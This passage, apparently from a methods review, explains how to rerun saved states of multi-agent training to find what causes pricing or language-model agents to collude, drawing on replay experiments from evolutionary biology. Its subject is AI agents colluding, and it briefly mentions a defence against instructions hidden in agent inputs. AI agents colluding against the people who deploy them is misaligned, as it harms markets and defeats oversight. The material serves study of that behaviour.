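Whether rounding differences matter depends on what the researcher measures. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) reports that repeated runs with the same seeds usually finished within about 0.02 of each other on the standard measure of a language model's error, a difference most readers would ignore. But in some set-ups, the same rounding could decide whether training stalled. A group of agents that may or may not start colluding is more like the second case. Rounding might hardly change the average price over many runs but still switch a particular run from one outcome to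 the other.

### Three levels of repeatability

With bitwise repeatability, a rerun gives the same numbers as the original, to the last bit. A researcher needs this to study one particular run. If an unchanged restart reproduces the collusion exactly, a restart without the private channel shows whether *this* group would have colluded without it, given the same random draws. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, where a calculation repeats on the same machine, from reproducibility across machines. Determinism is enough for a researcher who still has the original machine and software.

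One such pair is still weak evidence about the average effect of a change, because with other random draws both arms might have colluded, or neither.

At the second level, the arms use the same random draws for the same events, but rounding may differ. Setting the same seed isn't enough, because an ordinary generator produces numbers in sequence. If an agent in one arm makes one extra random choice, every later event in that arm gets a different number. Donaghy and colleagues use a generator that calculates each number directly from the seed and a position. A researcher could give each event its own position, such as "agent A's choice in round 1,200", so that it gets the same number in both arms regardless of what happened before. Shared random numbers make the arms easier to compare while they still resemble each other, but can't guarantee that a particular run will come out the same way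 twice.

At the third level, each restart is a new draw from the same distribution of possible continuations. Researchers using hosted language models often can't do better than this. They can estimate how likely the group is to collude from the saved state and how much a different reward changes that probability, but they can't determine why one run turned out as it did. Estimating an average effect requires only a faithful saved state and enough repeats.

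Researchers who train single models often settle for this level. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* used the normal, non-repeatable mode for its main experiment and states that a rerun will reproduce the reported distributions, but not necessarily the exact numbers. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) also makes no claim to exact repeatability. It uses three seeds in each arm and looks for effects consistent across them. With only three independent pairs of runs, all three would differ in the same direction a quarter of the time even if the change had no effect.

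### Tools that save and fork runs

Interphyre comes closest to a textbook controlled rerun. It saves the complete physical state when a chosen event occurs, such as a ball hitting a platform, then restores it in several branches, leaving one unchanged and making a single change in each of the others. Chandra and colleagues tested two layouts of a catapult puzzle this way. Removing a black ball ruined the throw only in the first layout, and shrinking a red ball ruined it only in the second. Averaging over both layouts would have made each change seem to matter half the time, hiding the fact that each was decisive in one layout.

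The guarantee covers only the physics. When a language model chooses the actions, the snapshot does not include the model's context or the randomness in its replies.

SocioVerse2 creates a branch by replay. It rebuilds the starting population, applies the stored actions of the original run up to the fork, and then asks the model for new decisions. This reproduces the shared history exactly, without model calls, as long as the environment responds the same way to the same actions. The paper attributes every later difference between two branches to the intervention. That is fair for agents that follow fixed rules with a fixed seed, but a language model may answer the same prompt differently in two branches even without an intervention, so the claim needs repeated runs of both. The paper's opinion study, which tests three interventions, used three runs, and four of the paper's seven case studies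 used only one.

In WhatIf, emergency planners can fork a simulated evacuation from any earlier round. After each round, the program stores everyone's position, conversation history and destination, and counters such as their exposure to a threat. If the full record for a round is missing, a fork can restore only a coarser one. Li and colleagues describe the restoration as exact, but their list of saved items includes no random-number state, although lightning strikes and whether people follow a coordinator both depend on chance. The people's decisions also come from a hosted model, gpt-4.1-nano. Two forks from the same round could therefore diverge in the next round even if the planner changes nothing. This is less of a problem for exploring what might go wrong, the use Li and colleagues recommend, than for estimating the effect of one announcement.

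retrain records even more, but for a single training update on a single GPU. It stores the exact text the model learned from, the earlier probabilities, the learning signal and the random-number state. It also stores a hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file does, for each of the important inputs. The replay then performs the update without generating any new text. The only setting that may differ is one that saves memory, and the program refuses to run if it finds any other difference, or if the researcher declared a difference that isn't there. It does not guarantee identical weights, as the 8% discrepancy shows, and a single update is far too short to study collusion. Its checks would be worth copying in any tool for controlled reruns, since an accidental second difference between the arms would ruin the comparison.

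### Restore, change nothing, compare

Before testing any cause, the researcher should check that an unchanged restart continues the original run. This check tests the equipment and comes before the unchanged reruns that serve as the experiment's controls.

The quickest check, which takes a few seconds, is to restore the saved state, save it again immediately, and compare the two files. Genesis World's clock, for example, would show up as a zero. This check can't reveal an item that the program never saves, so the next step is to restore the state and run a single round or update. If the actions differ, the likely causes are the random numbers, the environment or a missing part of an agent's context. If the actions match but the new weights don't, the optimizer state or the experience buffer may be missing.

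Faults are easiest to find in these early steps, before the effects of rounding and chance grow large enough to hide them. If the run should be bitwise repeatable, every number must match, and the first one that doesn't is a clue to what is missing.

Without it, the researcher needs to know how far apart two good restarts would be. The 150-million-parameter reproduction shows how to find out. The researcher restarts the same state at least twice and compares the distance between the restarts with each restart's distance from the original. If the restarts resemble each other but not the original, something is probably missing from the copy. retrain's documentation recommends choosing the measure and the tolerance beforehand, because almost any gap can look acceptable once the researcher has seen it.

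The same check works for behaviour. If the saved state is complete, the original continuation is one more draw from the possible continuations. Suppose a researcher makes 19 unchanged restarts and measures the profit gain in each. The original should have the highest or lowest of the 20 values only one time in ten. If it does so at one branch point, that is a reason to look more closely. If it does so at several, that would be strong evidence of a faulty copy.

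Researchers usually pick a run to study because the agents went on to collude, but collusion may have been an unlikely outcome at the branch point. If so, the original run would look unusual beside its restarts even if the copy were perfect. For this check, it is better to choose branch points at random, or by a rule fixed before the run, without looking at what happened next.

When agents use a hosted model, the provider can change it during the experiment, so the researcher should run the unchanged restarts at both the beginning and the end. If the later restarts behave differently, only arms that ran at the same time can be compared.

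## Designing the arms and calculating the effect

Runs usually still vary by chance after the branch point, so a researcher has to rerun each arm many times from the same state and compare the average outcomes.

### The effect at one state and across states

Call the measured outcome Y. It could be the profit gain over the last thousand rounds, or simply 1 if the agents collude and 0 if they don't. The effect of a change at one saved state is then

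effect at a state = (expected Y with the change) − (expected Y without it)

Each expected value is an average over all the possible random continuations of the run from that state, so a limited number of reruns can only estimate it.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this definition to score how well language models diagnose other agents' mistakes. The agents do simulated office work, such as issuing refunds. After a failed run, the model being tested picks one action and proposes a replacement. The benchmark then restores the state before that action and lets the agent continue five times after the replacement and five times after the original action. The effect is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original action. With five reruns per arm, each rate can change only in steps of 20 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference can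 be as large as 32 points. The effect at a single state is therefore very uncertain, and the benchmark averages over 62 states.

The average effect is the mean of the effects at a set of saved states. An average of −10 points could mean that the change makes collusion slightly less likely in every group, or that it stops collusion completely in one group out of ten and does nothing in the rest. The average also depends on which states are in the set. The average over all groups at round 1,000 may be very different from the average over only the groups that went on to collude.

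### Why the control has to be a rerun

The original run is a bad control, although using it would require no extra runs. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven language-model agents play Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf and vote to eliminate suspects. They saved 30 games at the start of each day, then reran each day with one player's messages reworded in simpler or richer English to see whether the others would vote differently.

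When the wording was simpler, about 16% of the other players' votes differed from those in the original game. In the unchanged reruns, 14.2% differed. The estimated effect of the simpler wording was therefore 2.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.7 to 4.8. A researcher who compared the reworded games only with the originals would have attributed all the changed votes to the wording.

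The original run is also a single draw, and the researcher often picked it because of how it ended. To test how stable such endings are, Canale and Soulis took 143 failed and successful runs and reran each five times from an early point, having the agent repeat its own action there. In 40 of them, the outcome was too unstable to use because a failed run succeeded in at least two of the five reruns, or a successful one failed in at least two. If a researcher edits a failed run of this kind and it then succeeds, the edit may not have caused the success.

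Restarting a run can itself change what happens. In *CivWorldBench*, which simulates civilizations in the open-source strategy game Freeciv, reloading a saved game makes the computer-controlled players reconsider their form of government. Changes of government therefore follow a different pattern after a reload, even if the researcher edits nothing. Both arms of a controlled rerun go through the reload, so its effect largely cancels out when the researcher compares them.

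### Four arms from one state

*CivWorldBench* restarts each suitable saved state in four ways. The edits in this example concern a civilization's aggression.

| Arm | What the researcher does | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited control | Reloads the state and changes nothing | That the restart caused the difference |
| Repeated control | Does the same again | That identical restarts give different results |
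| Real edit | Raises the aggression score by 90 | |
| Placebo edit | Raises the aggression score by 3 | That any edit made in this way would have done the same |

If the two controls match exactly, the software can repeat a run. Any difference between them gives a first idea of how much chance matters. With language-model agents, the controls will usually differ, so the researcher needs more than two.

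Control reruns can match one another and still fail to reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored 24 saved states of a simulated task in which tools fail at random. A fixed script, not a language model, chose the actions. The five copies of each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state lacked the random-number generator's position, so all five copies started from the same wrong position. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the generator's position as well, every copy matched the original.

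A comparison between two arms can still be valid if both have the same wrong starting point, but the researcher can no longer use it to say what would have happened in the original run. That claim requires comparing an unchanged rerun with the original, as described in the previous section.

The placebo edit matters because even a trivial edit can change how many random numbers the program uses, which shifts all the later draws. In *CivWorldBench*, only 13% of the saved turns compared were identical with and without the edit. Most of the differences were small or irrelevant to the measured quantities, 56% of which were exactly the same in the placebo and control arms. On average, placebo reruns differed from the control by 0.116 on a standardized scale, compared with 0.259 for reruns with a new seed. This comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of measurements.

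These placebo differences show how large an effect must be for a single pair of runs to reveal it. When a real edit changed a quantity at all, the change exceeded the typical placebo difference in only 48% of cases in the benchmark's basic worlds and 42% in its more varied ones. The other changes could easily be due to chance.

A placebo can do some harm. When the real edit destroys a large city, the placebo destroys a small one. The difference between these two arms is the effect of losing a large city instead of a small one, which is probably smaller than the effect of losing a large city instead of none. The full effect is the difference between the real-edit arm and the unedited control.

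For language-model agents, a good placebo sends the text through the same process without changing the property being tested. Li and colleagues used the same model to simplify or enrich a player's messages and to paraphrase them without making them simpler or richer. Votes differed from the original game 2.1 points less often after the neutral paraphrase than in the unchanged reruns, though the interval just includes zero. The simpler wording therefore seems to change votes 4.2 points more often than the paraphrase does, but only 2.1 points more often than an unchanged rerun. There is no obvious reason why paraphrasing would make votes more stable, so chance may account for much of the larger figure. Reporting both comparisons lets readers see this possibility.

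### Giving both arms the same luck

Chance makes the difference between two arms vary from one pair of reruns to the next. If X and Y are the outcomes in the two arms, then

variance of (X − Y) = variance of X + variance of Y − 2 × covariance of X and Y

The covariance between the two arms' outcomes is positive when the same random draws push both outcomes in the same direction. Giving both arms the same draws can therefore make the difference between their outcomes less variable, so the experiment needs fewer reruns. Sharing the draws doesn't change the expected difference.

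Researchers usually give both arms the same seed, but one extra random choice in either arm misaligns the later draws. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) shows how to keep them aligned.

Their solution, written for simulations of disease, ties each number to an event:

- Every type of decision, such as whether a person becomes infected, has its own generator. Its seed depends on the name of the decision.
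- At each time step, the program moves every generator to a position that depends only on the step. It doesn't matter how many numbers earlier steps used.
- Each simulated person has a fixed slot and always reads the number in that slot.
- When an event involves two people, the program combines their two numbers into one. Adding a third person to the simulation then leaves this number unchanged.

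One arm may have more births than the other, so if each newborn took the next free slot, one extra birth would shift the slots of all later newborns. The program instead uses the parent's own random numbers to pick each newborn's slot. A researcher with a league of learning agents could use the same method for agents that join midway, and use the combined numbers to decide who plays whom.

Klein and colleagues tested this on a simulated programme that prevents severe bleeding after childbirth. With a single random number generator, some pairs of runs had more deaths with the programme than without it, although nothing in the simulation could make it harmful. When the programme reached 10% of births, matching the random numbers to events gave the same precision with 38 times fewer runs. At 90%, it took only three times fewer runs, because the programme changed so many lives that the two arms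 had less in common.

The benefit of shared random numbers also fades with time. In a simulation of HIV prevention, estimating the number of infections averted without them took 24 times as many runs after five years, 2.3 times as many after twenty, and 1.4 times as many after fifty. Groups of learning agents would probably lose the benefit sooner, since each agent's change alters what the others learn. Shared random numbers should therefore help most with outcomes measured soon after the branch point.

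Runs of a language model can share random numbers too. In Gumbel-Max sampling, the model adds a random number to the score of each candidate word and picks the word with the highest total. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes recording these numbers and reusing them with an edited prompt, so that a word changes only if the edit shifts the scores enough. But if one reply is a word longer than the other, every later number applies to a different word. In a long conversation, it would make sense to give each message its own set of numbers, so that they line up again when the next message begins.

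This requires control over how the model samples its words, which a provider may not allow. Li and colleagues used a simpler method that works with hosted models. They stored every reply the models gave before the first reworded message and reused them in both the control and the reworded reruns, so the arms were identical up to that message.

### More states or more reruns?

Suppose a researcher has S saved states and restarts each one R times per arm. The precision of the estimated average effect depends on three quantities:

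- t, the spread (standard deviation) of the true effect across states
- w, the spread due to chance among reruns of the same arm from the same state
- r, the correlation that shared random numbers create between the two arms (0 if there is none)

The variance of the estimate is

t²/S + 2w²(1 − r)/(SR)

The first term reflects which states happened to be sampled, so only more states can reduce it. The second reflects chance variation after the branch point, which either more states or more reruns per state will reduce. The factor of 2 appears because both arms vary by chance. The formula assumes that the states come from independent runs and that chance variation is equally large in both arms.

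With t = 0.15, w = 0.3, r = 0 and a budget of 60 runs per arm, running 60 states once each gives a variance of 0.0225/60 + 0.18/60 = 0.003375 and a standard error of about 0.058. Running 6 states ten times each gives a variance of 0.0225/6 + 0.18/60 = 0.00675 and a standard error of about 0.082.

The 95% interval is about ±0.12 with 60 states and ±0.21 with 6, partly because such a small sample gives a poor estimate of the spread. An effect of 0.15 would usually be distinguishable from zero with 60 states but not with 6. More reruns wouldn't fix this, because even an unlimited number of reruns of 6 states would leave a standard error of 0.061, slightly larger than that from running 60 states once.

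Shared random numbers have the same limitation, since they reduce only the second term. If r were 0.5, the standard error would fall from 0.058 to 0.043 with 60 states, but only from 0.082 to 0.072 with 6.

If each state is run only once per arm, the researcher can't tell which states responded to the change and which differed only by chance. If the question is about one particular group, t no longer matters and all the reruns should start from that group's saved state. In the example, 60 runs per arm would measure the effect at that state with a standard error of 0.055, but wouldn't show whether other groups respond the same way.

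The formula also assumes that both arms start from the same states. If the researcher used different states in the two arms, one arm might get more groups that were already close to colluding. When the size of the effect is unrelated to how much a group colludes to begin with, this adds

2s²/S

to the variance, where s is the spread between states in the outcome without the change. With s = 0.3, the standard error rises from 0.058 to 0.080 for 60 states, and from 0.082 to 0.192 for 6. Fresh-start comparisons pay a similar price, because their groups don't share a history.

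The researcher needs guesses for t, w and r only to plan the experiment. Afterwards, the researcher can calculate the standard error by taking the difference between the two arms at each state and dividing the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of the number of states. The result includes all the sources of variation in the formula.

### Count states, not episodes

If 15 saved pairs each play five more episodes after the branch point, and each pair does the same thing in all five, the 75 episodes contain only 15 independent observations. If the agents collude in 60% of the episodes, treating each episode as independent would give a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, when the correct figure is 12.6.

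Resampling, also called the bootstrap, can take this into account. The computer draws 15 pairs at random from the 15, allowing repeats, and keeps all the episodes of each pair together. It recalculates the effect, then repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Cahyono resampled saved histories this way. With only five or six states, the interval tends to be too narrow.

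When several branch points come from one original run, the run is the right unit to resample. Li and colleagues had 289 combinations of a player and a day, but resampled the 30 games. *CivWorldBench* takes four branch points from each world and resamples worlds.

The exact sign test is an even simpler check. The researcher counts the states where the outcome was lower with the change and those where it was higher, ignoring ties. If the change had no effect, each untied state would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. In one of Cahyono's comparisons, collusion was lower in 6 of the 15 histories and tied in the other 9. The chance that six coin tosses all land the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32, so p = 0.031.

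The p-value can fall below 0.05 only with six or more untied states, because five give p = 0.063 even if they all go the same way. States that go the other way quickly weaken the evidence. For example, with 6 lower and 3 higher, p is 0.51.

The sign test doesn't use the size of each difference, so it can miss an effect that is large in only a few states. Li and colleagues used a test that does. For each game, they randomly kept or reversed the signs of all the differences together. They repeated this many times and counted how often the resulting average was at least as far from zero as the actual average.

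An experiment with several arms and several measures also needs a correction for the number of tests. Li and colleagues ran 15 tests, and the smallest p-value was 0.009, for the effect of richer wording on votes compared with the neutral paraphrase. They used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests and the others by progressively smaller numbers. This raised the 0.009 to 0.13, so the experiment gives no firm evidence that wording affects votes.

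### Edits that change two things at once

Restarting from the same state doesn't guarantee that the arms differ in only one way. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, write that such a fork "does not by itself prove causal identification". They want researchers to state what they held fixed, how often they repeated each arm, and what else could explain the difference. Their planned test of a travel-booking agent uses the same model, prompt, memory, tools, seed and upcoming flight cancellation in every arm. The arms differ only in whether the program checks the agent's authority before any purchase. They report no results from this test.

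Changing only one thing is harder when the edit is a piece of text. Li and colleagues also reworded messages to be blunter or more polite, and two researchers checked a sample of the results. When the rewriting model had to hint, both researchers thought the meaning had survived in only 1 of 13 messages. If the other players had reacted to the hints, we couldn't have told whether the politeness or the changed meaning was the cause.

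Deleting messages raises a similar problem, because it shortens the context as well as removing what the messages said. Replacing them with neutral text of the same length is better. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues on repeated social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better by cooperating. Liu and colleagues replaced rounds in an 80-round history with invented rounds in which the agents had cooperated. In one model, this raised cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4%. The history stayed the same length, so its length alone can't explain the change.

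An edited memory may also contradict the agent's environment. Suppose an agent has approved a faulty file, and the researcher deletes the approval from its memory but leaves the file in place. The rerun then measures the effect of remembering the approval but not the approval's effect on the environment, and it puts the agent in a situation that would be unlikely to arise naturally. To measure the total effect, the researcher has to branch before the approval, or undo both the memory and the approval's consequences.

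An extra arm can sometimes separate the effects of two changes that were made together. The private channel in Nakamura's experiment gave two agents both secrecy and more room to communicate. A third arm could give the same pair an extra channel that everyone can read. If the agents collude only when the channel is private, the extra room is not enough to explain the collusion.

*Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) uses a third arm to check whether the editing process itself changed the behaviour. All three arms continue from the same saved beginning, the first with one part of the system intact, the second with that part altered, and the third with the alteration reversed. The software checks that all other parts are the same in the three arms. If reversing the alteration restores the original behaviour, a lasting side effect of the editing process is unlikely to have caused the change.

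### Two causes, either of which is enough

If either of two causes can keep a group colluding, removing just one will seem to do nothing. Suppose two pricing agents have a private channel and a record of past prices, and the researcher removes each of them alone and both together. The shares of reruns in which they collude might be as follows:

| | Record kept | Record deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Channel open | 90% | 88% |
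| Channel closed | 87% | 10% |

Closing the channel lowers collusion by 3 points and deleting the record lowers it by 2, but doing both lowers it by 80. Testing only one change at a time would suggest that neither matters. Cahyono saw this pattern in one model, whose agents kept colluding at nearly the same rate after losing any one part of their memory but stopped when they lost all of it.

Now suppose the agents need both the channel and the record. The four figures might then be 90%, 12%, 11% and 10%. Either change alone would end nearly all the collusion, and making both would add almost nothing. Someone who tested only the channel would be right that closing it works, but might mistake the channel for the only cause.

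Only the fourth arm, with both removed, reveals causes that can substitute for each other. *AgentSentry* (2026), a defence against malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, replays the same moment in four such arms, which combine the user's original or masked request with the original or cleaned material.

To measure how much the effect of one change depends on the other, the researcher calculates how much closing the channel lowers collusion when the agents have the record and when they don't, then takes the difference. In the table, the reductions are 3 points with the record and 78 without it, a difference of 75. This comparison uses four arms instead of two, so its standard error is about 1.4 times as large for the same number of reruns per arm.

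With many possible causes, testing every combination becomes impractical. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values, which give each cause its average contribution over all the orders in which the causes could be added. These averages can hide how many causes an operator must remove to prevent the outcome. Two causes each get half the credit whether either one is enough or both are necessary, but the operator would have to remove both in the first case and only one in the second. With two causes, it is better to report the results for all four combinations.

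### States chosen because the agents colluded

To find out what ends collusion, a researcher has to start with groups that collude, so the result applies only to such groups. For example, if half of all groups collude, and closing the channel lowers collusion by 60 points in those groups and has no effect in the rest, the average effect across all groups is 30 points.

The rule for selecting colluding groups can also affect the results. Cahyono saved only pairs that began to collude within ten rewarded episodes. Cahyono acknowledges that the reported persistence rates may be too high, since slower pairs might also give up collusion more easily. Li and colleagues avoided this kind of selection by rerunning every day of every game with each living player in turn as the speaker whose words were changed.

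Selection can also create a false recovery. If the researcher saves each group when its price is unusually high, the price will tend to fall afterwards in every arm. New unchanged reruns reveal this. Reruns that influenced which states were selected shouldn't be reused as controls.

Discarding reruns *after* the branch point is more dangerous, because the change may affect which ones remain. Suppose closing the channel makes prices unstable in most groups, and the researcher drops every rerun in which prices never settle. The changed arm then keeps mainly the groups least affected by closing the channel, so the effect looks too small. It is safer to keep the unsettled reruns and decide in advance how to score them. If a crash forces the researcher to restart an arm under new settings, they have to rerun the control as well. *CivWorldBench* does this when a simulation fails and needs a new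 seed.

### When the measure has no room to move

If agents collude in 100% of unchanged reruns, no change can raise the rate, and a change that weakens collusion may not lower it. Cahyono notes that two of the three models had rates so close to 100% that partial effects could have gone unnoticed.

The sign test above comes from one of these models. Its control arm was at 100%, so the experiment could not have detected an increase. The p-value is still valid, because if the change had no effect, the occasional lapses would have been just as likely to appear in the control.

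A limit of this kind can also look like two causes that substitute for each other. The channel and the record may each make collusion more profitable, and either one alone may make it profitable enough that nearly every pair colludes. Removing one would then weaken the collusion without changing how often it occurs. A more gradual measure could show the difference. With pricing agents, the researcher can force one agent to cut its price in each arm and compare how much that agent loses. With language-model agents, the researcher can offer increasing rewards for following the rules and record the reward at which they stop colluding.

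## Finding when in training the behaviour became likely

To compare arms, a researcher must choose a saved state to start them from. The last one before the agents began to collude may be too late, because collusion may by then be almost certain whatever the researcher changes. The event that made it likely may have happened much earlier, when the agents still behaved in an ordinary way. To find it, a researcher can restart the group from several saved states, change nothing, and count how often collusion follows from each. Evolutionary biologists developed this method with bacteria.

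### Parallel and analytic replays

In 1989, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked whether life would turn out the same if someone could rewind its history and run it again. He doubted it, and regretted that nobody could do the experiment. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews the small versions of it that biologists have done since.

In a parallel replay, several initially identical populations evolve under the same conditions, which shows how often an outcome arises from that starting point. Calvano's 1,000 pricing sessions with identical settings use this design.

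In an analytic replay, the researcher restarts one population from several points in its own past and compares how often the outcome returns. The restarts differ only in their starting point. The design requires saved copies of the population from each point, which researchers can keep for microbes because microbes survive freezing. Analytic replays are still uncommon. Of the 51 laboratory studies in the 2018 review, 5 used them and 35 used parallel replays.

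### The citrate experiment

Richard Lenski's laboratory founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone in 1988 and has frozen samples of each every 500 generations. The bacteria live on a small amount of glucose. Their medium also contains about 13 times as much citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. Shortly before generation 31,500, one population evolved the ability to use citrate. The other eleven still had not after more than 65,000 generations.

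This may have taken one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time, or it may have taken several, with the earlier ones needed before the last could have any effect. In an analytic replay, restarts from early and late samples should succeed equally often if a single rare mutation was enough, but restarts from later samples should succeed more often if earlier mutations were needed first.

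In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) ran this test by replaying the population's evolution thousands of times, starting from clones taken at 16 points in its history. Citrate use evolved again only in replays started from clones of generation 20,000 or later. At least one preparatory mutation had therefore probably arisen by then, more than 11,000 generations before anyone could have seen the trait.

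The early failures are convincing because so many cells were tested. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, reports no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, and none among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. The true rate in the ancestor is therefore very probably below one in 2.8 trillion. The rate among later clones was higher but still very low. Someone who had tried only 20 restarts from each sample might have seen no citrate users and concluded that nothing had changed.

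The 2018 review gives a more complicated history, based on later work. Citrate use would have been slightly beneficial in the ancestor, but cells that were much better at using glucose were taking over at the time and would have outcompeted the few that could use citrate. As the population adapted to glucose, the trait became harmful. Further mutations made it slightly beneficial again when no strong competitor was spreading, and the citrate users survived long enough to improve.

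A behaviour can therefore become more likely because it is easier to reach or easier to keep. The same may be true of learning agents. The prices set by Asker's two programs matched 22 times before they stayed matched, so the difficulty was in keeping a match.

### Potentiation along a lineage

Biologists call the quantity measured in these experiments potentiation. Ferguson (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Historical Contingency in Evolution*, defines it as the likelihood that a trait evolves from a given starting genotype or population. A potentiating change raises that likelihood without producing the trait.

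The frozen bacteria samples are up to 500 generations apart, so reruns from them show only roughly when a behaviour became likely. In *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, Ferguson and Ofria (2023) used small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete, so they could restart evolution from every step. Each program had to follow a path by turning left or right as signalled. The numbers that signalled "left" and "right" were different for every newborn program, so it couldn't inherit them and had to learn them during its life.

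Ferguson and Ofria first ran a parallel replay, evolving 200 populations from the same ancestor. In 16 of them (8%), the most common program at the end could learn. They chose four of these 16 populations and traced the ancestors of each one's most common program back to the start. They founded 50 new populations from each 50th ancestor, up to the thousandth, and counted how many evolved learning. They then repeated this for every ancestor in the stretch where that number had risen most.

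In each lineage, one step stood out:

| Lineage | Change in potentiation at the step | Immediate effect on the program | Steps until learning appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rose to 92% | None | 53 |
| B | Rose from 44% to 80% | Helpful | 91 |
| C | Rose by 64 points | Harmful | 26 |
| D | Rose by 50 points | None | 8 |

These steps would not have attracted attention at the time. The mutation in lineage C even ruined the program's performance at first. Until then, the program had told left from right by checking which number was smaller, which works half the time. The mutation made it check whether two numbers were equal instead, and other mutations soon turned this new check into reliable learning.

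Potentiation can also fall. In lineage A it passed 50% at step 432, then dropped to 20% by step 480, because mutations dismantled a piece of code that would have been useful for learning but had no use yet.

The exact sizes of the jumps are uncertain. With 50 restarts per step and a true probability near 50%, the difference between two neighbouring steps has a standard error of 10 points. Among 50 to 100 such differences, the largest would often reach 20 to 25 points by chance. Ferguson and Ofria counted a step as potentiating from 25 points upwards, which is not a strict threshold. The four largest jumps ranged from 36 to 64 points and are unlikely to be pure noise, especially in lineage A, where potentiation stayed high in every later test. But a jump picked for being the largest is probably somewhat smaller than measured. New restarts from the ancestors on either side of it would give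 a fairer estimate.

They also left out populations that died before reproducing, which in the worst case reduced 50 restarts to 38. This could distort the comparison if a mutation affects how many populations die.

### A successful run has to show a rise

Suppose 8% of all groups in some training set-up end up colluding. At the final round, potentiation is 100% for those groups and 0% for the rest, so the average is 8%. If every restart runs to that same final round, the average across all groups is also 8% at every earlier round, because the groups' chances of ending up colluding must average out to the share that do.

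When a researcher picks a group because it colluded, its potentiation must have risen at some point, so the rise itself is not a discovery. The replay shows when it rose and whether the rise was sudden or gradual.

Groups that never colluded are also worth replaying, because their potentiation has to fall, and the fall may show what prevents collusion. Ferguson, Ofria and Bohm (2024) included failed runs in *Predicting the Unpredictable*. They simulated a row of 512 very simple organisms and measured the chance that the population would cross a dip in fitness to reach a higher peak. They replayed 24 runs, ten of which had never crossed, restarting each run 1,000 times from every fourth generation. They then restarted three of the runs 10,000 times from every generation. One of the failed runs briefly had a better than even chance of crossing. Later, a single mutation at the edge of the spreading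 group cut its chance from over 25% to under 10%, and it never recovered.

The argument about averages assumes that every restart ends at the same final round. Ferguson and Ofria ran their restarts this way, so an ancestor from late in the run got only the time that remained. Blount and colleagues instead gave every restart the same number of generations, as laboratory work usually requires. The first method estimates how likely the original run was, at each point, to show the behaviour by its end. The second compares the states themselves, since early states get no more time than late ones. The first is more natural for training runs with a fixed schedule, in which agents experiment less as the rounds go by, because running a late state far beyond its schedule would put the agents in conditions that the original run never reached.

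### What gets lost when only some agents are saved

Ferguson and Ofria filled each restarted population from one ancestor, and the citrate experiment started from single clones, so neither restored the whole population as it had been. In the preprint *Summarizing Populations*, Escondo and Ferguson (2026) measured how much this matters.

They used populations of 1,000 strings of 20 bits and asked how often a population would find the best possible string within 100 generations. They then estimated potentiation at each of the first 25 generations in four ways and compared the results with those from the complete population:

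| What they restored | Result compared with the full population |
|---|---|
| The complete population | (baseline) |
| Copies of the most common string | Too low |
| Copies of the ancestor of the eventual winner | Too high |
| A random 10%, 5% or 1%, copied up to full size | Slightly too low on average, and more variable the smaller the sample |

When a promising string first appears, it is one among 1,000 and may well die out. Restarting from the winner's ancestor removes that risk by filling the population with copies of it at once, so potentiation seems to rise too early. Restarting from the most common string misses the promising one until it has spread, so potentiation seems to rise too late. Escondo and Ferguson conclude that the digital-learning experiment probably overestimated potentiation and that the citrate experiment probably underestimated changes in potentiation, although neither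 method is far off on average.

For a league of learning agents, saving only the highest-scoring agent is roughly like copying the most common string. If one or two agents have just begun to coordinate, and coordination doesn't yet raise their scores much, the copy leaves them out. Saving only the earlier versions of the agents that ended up colluding leaves out the competitors that might have stopped them.

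The direction of the error is less predictable with learning agents, though, because a pricing agent's profit depends on the agents around it, while a string's fitness in the bit-string experiment doesn't depend on the other strings. An agent surrounded by copies of itself also has a partner it never trained with. The safest policy is to save every agent. If that takes too much storage, several different random samples are better than one, because the estimate from a single 1% sample could be far above or below the true value.

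### An illustration with four checkpoints

Suppose two pricing agents train for a million rounds and settle into collusion at round 900,000. The researcher has a complete saved state, or checkpoint, from each of four earlier rounds, restarts each one 20 times with new random numbers, and runs every restart to round 1,000,000. The counts here are invented:

| Checkpoint | Restarts that colluded | 95% interval for the true probability |
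|---|---|---|
| Round 200,000 | 1 of 20 | 1% to 24% |
| Round 400,000 | 2 of 20 | 3% to 30% |
| Round 600,000 | 14 of 20 | 48% to 85% |
| Round 800,000 | 19 of 20 | 76% to 99% |

These are Wilson intervals. If p is the observed share, n the number of restarts and z = 1.96, the two ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 standard errors, works badly near 0% and 100%. For 1 of 20, it puts the lower end of the interval at −5%.

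The intervals for rounds 400,000 and 600,000 don't overlap, so the chance of collusion almost certainly rose between them, and researchers can narrow the search to those rounds. The rise from 14 to 19 is less certain, with p = 0.09 on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. If prices had looked competitive until round 900,000, a researcher who studied only the last rounds before that would have been looking at least 300,000 rounds too late.

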